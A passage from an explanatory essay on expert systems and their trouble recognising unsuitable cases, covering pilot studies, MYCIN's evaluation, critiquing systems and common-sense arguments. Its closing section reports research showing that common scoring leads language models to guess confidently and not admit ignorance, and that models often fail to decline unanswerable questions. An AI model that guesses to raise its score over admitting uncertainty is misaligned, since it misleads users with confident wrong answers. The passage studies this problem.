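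One pilot who made the wrong choice first compared the suggested route with the original one. He then looked at the weather and sketched a western route of his own. The program predicted moderate turbulence on the last third of the western route, so he rejected it and took the eastern one. He told the researchers afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

Several pilots who received automatic suggestions rejected the western route because of turbulence alone, then accepted the program's suggestion by default, without examining the weather around it as critically. Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. These pilots had checked the advice, but only by finding a fault in the alternative.

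In the version with suggestions on request, the program proposed the eastern route if a pilot asked for no turbulence or rain, and the western route if he allowed a little of each. The stricter request produced the more dangerous route because the gap between the thunderstorms was clear in the forecast. A pilot could hardly have guessed this from the controls.

Leaving more of the work to the pilot did not remove the problem. One pilot who sketched his route chose the eastern one unaided. He picked one navigation point at a time, looking only at the nearest storms, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. Another went all the way round the storms to the east, using 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required.

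All the pilots had worked on two flights with sound suggestions before reaching the one with a poor suggestion. This may have made them more willing to trust the program, but the experiment cannot show how much, because they all saw the flights in the same order. People who use a generally reliable system at work are in much the same position when it first fails.

Whether suggestions do more good than harm depends on how often they are bad and how much harm a bad one does. On the second flight, 40 per cent of the sketching pilots and none of those with automatic suggestions chose an inferior route. On the third, the figures were 10 and 40 per cent. If all flights were like one of these two, and choosing the route between the thunderstorms were 100 times as bad as a slow detour, automatic suggestions would do more good than harm only if fewer than about one flight in 76 were like the third.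 This estimate is very rough because each group had only ten pilots.

### Can experts compensate?

One objection is that professionals know their subject and will correct a program's mistakes. The pilots' results give this some support, since 13 of the 20 whose version could suggest routes settled on something other than the poor eastern route.

However, Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a pilot's performance and the amount or type of his flying experience, or his experience with computers. With so few pilots, only a strong relationship would have been visible. The pilot who changed his mind afterwards evidently knew enough to prefer the western route, but he had not applied that knowledge when he made his choice.

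Smith, McCoy and Layton also studied 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground. They concluded from both groups that a suggestion has a significant effect if it comes early, while the person is still assessing the problem. It can affect how they see the situation and which solution they prefer, so a poor suggestion can push them strongly towards a poor decision. This is a serious problem for the safety valve, which works only if the person's judgment is reasonably independent of the program's.

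Users may also reject advice without having detected an error in it. On the fourth flight, the program suggested passing north of a single storm near Dallas. A third of the pilots went south instead because the storm was moving north-east, although this took three more minutes and 368 more pounds of fuel. Layton and colleagues regarded both choices as defensible. A company that counted how often its staff overruled a program would therefore include differences of preference along with the program's mistakes.

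The pilots were also in a good position to compensate. They could examine the weather themselves, and they knew from training what a storm might do. The driver of the electric car has only the program's diagnosis, and probably consulted the program because they could not make their own. Countrywide's underwriters, however skilled, could not correct a loan that CLUES had wrongly approved, because they never saw it.

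### Letting the person go first

Critiquing reverses the usual order by having the person work on the problem while the program comments on each step or on the result. The MYCIN team experimented with this in ONCOCIN, the adviser on cancer treatment. The physician entered a plan, and the program interrupted only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own. The team mainly wanted to avoid the drawbacks of MYCIN's consultations, in which physicians had to ask a machine for help. But critiquing also means that the person forms an opinion before seeing the program's.

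Researchers tested whether this reduces errors in blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist mixes the patient's plasma with test cells that carry known markers, to check for antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. Suppose one test cell carries marker K but not E, and another carries E but not K. If only the first reacts, the patient appears to have an antibody against K and none against E. But an antibody against E may be present and too weak to react, in which case ruling it out is a mistake.

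*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1996) compares two roles for a program in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. In one design, the program completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. In the other, the technologists did the analysis themselves and the program commented as they worked. The first design led to 29 per cent more errors.

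That comparison does not show whether automating parts of the analysis was worse than having no program, because both groups had one. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used AIDA, a critiquing system, with others who had no computer support. Over four cases, the AIDA group misdiagnosed less often. If the system had made no difference, a result like this would have occurred by chance less than once in 200,000 experiments.

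This is good evidence that critiquing can reduce people's errors, but weaker evidence that it protects them from the program's errors. The single rate for all four cases does not separate those that fit the program's knowledge from any that did not. The example with the two markers shows what may happen in a case that does not fit.

Suppose the program always rules out an antibody, such as anti-E, when a test cell with the matching marker fails to react. If the program does this step automatically, the technologist receives a table with anti-E already crossed out. If it only comments on the technologist's work, a technologist who has kept anti-E open, perhaps because of the patient's history, will get an unjustified objection but has a reason to overrule it. If the technologist has crossed out anti-E, the program will not comment, because it would have done the same.

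Critiquing therefore limits the harm from an incompetent program mainly when the person has already reached a better answer and is prepared to defend it. It does not protect against a mistake that the person and the program share, and may even make one harder to discover, because the technologist could easily take the absence of criticism for approval when the program lacks the knowledge to detect the mistake.

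The person must also be able to attempt the problem. A mechanic could enter "main battery flat" for the electric car and dismiss the program's objection, but most drivers would have no diagnosis to enter. Critiquing suits professionals who want a check on their own work, but it does not serve one of the original purposes of expert systems, helping people who had no specialist available.

For flight planning, Layton and colleagues proposed changes that would keep the program's help in searching for routes. The program could display the best route on each side of the storm, so that the pilot had to look at the weather to choose. It could also warn the pilot when a route came too close to a developing storm, or not suggest such a route. A simple version of the warning would need only a safety margin around each storm. It would not require information about how forecasts go wrong, although someone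 would have to realise in advance that they do.

These remained proposals. Layton and colleagues cautioned that a pilot might concentrate on the routes the program displayed and miss a better one, or fail to notice that a suggestion was poor. Users may also miss problems that the system does flag. In the thyroid experiment, only about one warning in seven was justified, and a user who has checked six sound answers in a row may not look very carefully at the next one.

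## Why was knowledge of limits so hard to build?

Users caught only some of a program's mistakes, so a program that recognised its own limits would have been useful. Researchers worked on this from the 1970s, but few of their methods got beyond a demonstration, and the best-tested one still missed errors. Several explanations may each be partly true. If the obstacle was logical, more effort would not have removed it, but different tests or customers might have been enough if builders merely had little reason to try.

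### A checker has limits too

The garage could add a second program to check whether the first can diagnose a given car. The second program would also have a limited set of rules or cases, so it would misjudge some cars. A third program could look for those errors, but it would have the same weakness. According to this argument, adding more programs can't establish that the first is competent, because nothing checks the last one added.

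Before they turned to prudence, Kang and Compton built an experimental checker that searched the knowledge base for rules that a case had not reached but would have satisfied. They wanted to imitate a person who has settled on an answer but begins to doubt it when reminded of a quite different situation. Compton and colleagues still thought the idea useful, but the checker depended on knowledge already in the system, so it could not warn of a case outside the system's experience, such as the electric car.

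However, an incomplete checker can still work if it fails on different cases from the program it checks. In the harder version of the thyroid experiment, 28 answers in 1,000 were wrong and the warnings missed 14 per cent of these, which left about four wrong answers without a warning. If a second, independent check also missed 14 per cent, only about one answer in 1,800 would be wrong without a warning. A third would reduce this to about one in 13,000. No number of checks would catch every error, but after a few, the errors still missed would hardly matter.

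This calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose that half of the four remaining errors involve facts that nobody recorded. No check that works from the record can find these, so about two errors in 1,000 cases would remain however many checks the builder added. Each check would also raise false alarms. Adding a second independent check with the thyroid system's false-alarm rate would increase false alarms from 150 to about 280 in 1,000 cases.

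Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different sources of information. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives the example of a high fever and a high white cell count, which both indicate how severe an infection is. The first is measured at the bedside and the second in the laboratory, so a single mistake is unlikely to affect both. People can also misjudge their own competence, but doctors still refer patients. The regress therefore rules out a perfect checker, but it does not explain why most systems had no checker.

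### Would common sense have helped?

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed brittleness on a lack of general knowledge. They compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a sheer edge. People reach the edge of what they know too, but their plateau is wider and the slope beyond it gentler. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on experience with electrical devices, such as switching it off and on again, and then on experience with machines of any kind, such as giving it a shake. A program that diagnoses skin diseases lacks this broader knowledge, so it might conclude that an old car with reddish spots had measles.

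The car example is hypothetical, but MYCIN made a real error of the same kind when it accepted a male patient with amniotic fluid. A program containing the fact that only living things get diseases could at least have rejected the car.

Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had weaker evidence for this explanation than for their main claim, that a program's competence comes mostly from specific knowledge of its field. They called the main claim a principle and this one only a hypothesis. Their evidence for the hypothesis came largely from programs for understanding language and for learning. They had no example of an expert system that became less brittle after gaining general knowledge.

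Compton and colleagues objected that expert systems also made stupid errors inside their own fields. The thyroid errors that their warnings missed are an example. Deciding whether several slightly abnormal results add up to a disorder takes specialist knowledge, however much everyday knowledge a system has.

A program also has to connect general facts with specialist ones. In a letter about a draft of the paper, McCarthy (1987) described a program that has information about horses and about children's birthday parties, but none that links the two. If someone proposed bringing a horse to a party to give rides, the program would have to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages, what the others do while one child rides, and what to do about frightened children. Neither set of information includes the answers. McCarthy also asked whether someone could teach MYCIN that events happen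 in time, or that bacteria are organisms, by adding rules, or whether the program would need rewriting. He guessed that it needed a new foundation, but that its existing rules could be moved there more or less intact.

The amount of knowledge needed was a further problem. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that doubling that number would take a program much of the way to the level of the best experts. But they also estimated that a writer can assume any reader knows many hundreds of thousands of things, perhaps a few million. No company would collect a million facts to protect a system of 1,000 rules. Lenat therefore began the Cyc project to collect the facts once for everyone. He worked on it for almost 40 years, but it did not become the foundation for other people's expert systems.

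### Can anyone write down what everyone takes for granted?

Some critics thought the task was impossible. The best known was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote some of his criticism with his brother Stuart. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe the view they opposed, that minds and digital computers are both physical symbol systems, which use symbols to represent features of the world and rules to represent the relations between them. According to Brey (2001), Hubert Dreyfus drew his objections from phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that starts from how people experience and deal with the world.

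Applied to expert systems, the argument goes roughly as follows. Every rule holds only under ordinary conditions. To state the rule in full, its author would have to list those conditions, but each item on the list also holds only under further conditions. People manage without a list because they understand what is ordinary mostly through practical skill, not through facts they could recite. A program has only the list, so it cannot recognise every case in which conditions are no longer ordinary.

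Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores reached a similar conclusion in their 1986 book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. A stricter definition of "water" would not solve the problem, because what counts as water depends on why the person is asking. Somebody who wanted to keep the refrigerator dry might need to know about the water in the aubergine.

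Winograd, in *Thinking machines*, later traced the field's difficulties to a philosophy he called "patchwork rationalism" rather than to the details of circuits or logic. Denning (1988), in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*, pointed out that designers build expert systems from descriptions of actions, so the program lacks anything an expert does but does not describe. The position of the gear lever, missing from Rule 1, is a small example.

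McCarthy disagreed with this view but provided some of the best evidence for it. He had advocated programs with common sense since the 1950s, yet he conceded that expressing such knowledge in formal terms "has proved very difficult" (McCarthy, 1989). He did not conclude that it was impossible, and he thought that far too few scientists were working on it. Clancey had met the same difficulty on a small scale when physicians could not explain rules they followed every day.

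But a program can give some useful warnings without a complete list of ordinary conditions. The thyroid system had no such list, and its warnings still caught most of the errors.

Pride helped engineers at Xerox design the paper paths inside copiers. Bobrow and colleagues explain that its builders expected some design knowledge to be missing at every stage of development. Pride checked each design against constraints, such as a requirement that one roller be at least 1.2 times as wide as its partner. When a design broke a constraint, Pride tried the remedies stored with that constraint, such as widening the first roller or narrowing the second. If none worked, it prompted the engineer for guidance. Pride could therefore detect that it was stuck without identifying what knowledge was missing.

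Both systems depended on people, who chose what went into a patient's record and wrote Pride's constraints. The argument from background understanding therefore helps explain which errors go undetected, but it does not show that partial warnings are impossible.

### Ten patients with meningitis

A simpler explanation is that builders had little reason to try. They improved their systems using test cases, which nearly always came from the system's own field. For example, the best-known evaluation of MYCIN, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), compared the program with nine human prescribers on ten patients.

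*Major Lessons from This Work* describes the cases as randomly selected, but Yu and colleagues report that a physician chose them. The physician did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules. All the patients had infectious meningitis and were hard to diagnose. The selection had to include one to three viral cases and at least one tuberculous, one fungal and one bacterial case.

MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious diseases faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written case summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

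| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
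| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, although the best faculty member was only two ratings behind. In the three cases where it failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges wanted a different or additional drug.

This is good evidence that MYCIN could choose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists, but it does not show whether MYCIN would have recognised a patient it should not advise on. For instance, bleeding around the brain can cause a severe headache and a stiff neck, as meningitis does, but no patient in the study had it. The viral cases tested whether a prescriber would hold back unnecessary antibiotics, which is a decision within the field. A prescriber could also recommend laboratory tests instead of drugs, but the judges could only rate a recommendation as equivalent to their own, an acceptable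 alternative or unacceptable. They had no separate way to credit a program for referring a patient to another specialist.

Yu and colleagues chose the cases because they reasonably thought that a random or consecutive sample of meningitis patients might be too uniform to test either MYCIN or the physicians fully. Their selection made the test harder but kept it within MYCIN's field.

*The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 MYCIN book, shows that this was a general approach. It defines a formal test as one that shows whether a system can handle almost any problem "from its domain of expertise". It lists six things to evaluate, but recognising unsuitable cases is not one of them: the quality of the advice, the reasoning, the dialogue with the user, the hardware, efficiency and cost. Only a few systems had even reached formal testing. The chapter's main examples are MYCIN and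 PROSPECTOR, a system that advised geologists on mineral deposits.

The chapter also discusses a patient whose infection turns out to be caused by a rare organism that neither MYCIN nor the specialists had expected. The team counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if they were all wrong. This standard is fair for testing whether a program performs like an expert, but it gives builders no reason to make the program more cautious where experts are also ignorant.

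In an earlier evaluation, the judges knew they were rating a program, and one doubted that the computer had an adequate sense of how sick the patient was, writing that one would have to see such a patient to judge. The team treated such comments as bias and hid the program's identity in the meningitis study. This made the comparison fairer, but it also removed an opportunity for judges to object that a case was unsuitable for a computer.

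The experts often disagreed about what good treatment was, which would have complicated even a better test. On average, two judges in the meningitis study agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 per cent of the time. The judges accepted 53.5 per cent of the prescriptions overall, and two people who accepted that share at random would agree about half the time. The team would have needed a more settled standard for a correct answer to locate the boundary of MYCIN's competence exactly.

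Lack of pressure explains well why few builders attempted the problem, but not why those who did had such mixed results. The researchers who tested prudence on bank fraud counted missed errors and false alarms, so they had good reason to reduce both, yet one of their two methods missed most of the errors on the bank's numerical data.

### Choosing a narrow field was cheaper

Instead of building a program that recognised unsuitable cases, a company could choose a task with few of them. Bobrow and colleagues advised builders to look for problems that take an expert an hour or two, because longer ones were probably too complex and open-ended. They called tasks that depend on common sense a "tar pit" to avoid, and recommended expert systems for routine work rather than exotic or rare work. They turned down a request for a system to design device controllers (the circuits that connect equipment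 to a computer) because every controller had its own requirements.

Specific knowledge also produced results quickly. Lenat and Feigenbaum give an example from DENDRAL, a program that worked out molecular structures. For one chemical formula, three-dimensional geometry allowed 42,867,912 arrangements of the atoms. Rules about chemical bonds reduced these to 14,715,814, and further chemical knowledge left about a million. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left only one. The benefit of knowing which molecules DENDRAL could not analyse would have been harder for a chemist to see.

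The experts' time was expensive, and they had plenty of ordinary work to do. Digital Equipment Corporation's system for checking computer orders had about 750 rules when the company tested the first version in 1980. It grew to about 3,500 and took more than 50 person-years. The company had people look for gaps in the system's knowledge. A group of staff sorted the reported problems into types, including incomplete knowledge, and a particular person was responsible for correcting each type. By 1986 the system handled more than 97 per cent of orders for one family of computers, and Bobrow and colleagues had heard that it repaid its development cost every few months. A program that recognised its own gaps would have had to do so better or more cheaply than the staff did.

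Unnecessary warnings take up users' time, and so do extra questions. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that MYCIN's 50 or 60 questions were already more than most physicians wanted to answer. Ten more questions to check that the patient was suitable would have lengthened the consultation by about a fifth, and nearly all the answers would have been unremarkable.

Choosing a narrow field saves money only if somebody keeps unsuitable cases out, and the narrower the field, the more cases are unsuitable. Bobrow and colleagues wanted the knowledge engineer to define the expected limits of a system's knowledge and the conditions under which it no longer applied, but they observed that knowledge bases often did not specify these limits. Builders could therefore know where a system's knowledge stopped without putting that information into the program. They faced no logical or philosophical obstacle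 to recording the limits they knew, though this would not have covered limits that nobody foresaw.

### Do programs without rules do better?

Language models offer a way to examine whether the difficulty came from using rules. A language model learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large amount of it. It stores what it learns as numerical weights, without anyone writing rules for it about medicine or cars.

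A rule-based program can easily detect when none of its rules applies, which is one advantage it has over a language model. A language model can always produce another word, so it has to learn when to answer "I don't know."

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that the usual tests teach models the opposite. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10 per cent sure then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is *p*, guessing then gains on average

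p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60 per cent sure does better to decline.

OpenAI, where Kalai worked, published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions.

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
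| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

By the usual score, o4-mini is slightly better. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score -51 per 100 questions and the newer model -4. The newer model declined about half the questions and still had almost as many right answers, so it would probably have got most of the declined questions wrong. The models differ in more than their willingness to decline, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scoring. But it shows that a model can decline far more often with little loss of correct answers, which counts against the view that useful recognition of limits is impossible. It also fits the explanation from lack of pressure.

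In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 language models would decline to answer questions that have no good answer. The questions came from 20 data sets and included some with false premises, some that left out necessary information and some to which nobody knows the answer. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 per cent worse at it on average, even on mathematics and science questions, where such training is meant to help. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the rates may have changed.

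These results weaken the common-sense explanation. A language model is trained on far more everyday knowledge than Lenat planned to collect, and could easily explain why a car cannot have measles. Yet the models in *AbstentionBench* did not reliably recognise questions they should not answer. General knowledge can prevent absurd answers, but a model also has to use it to check whether the question can be answered.
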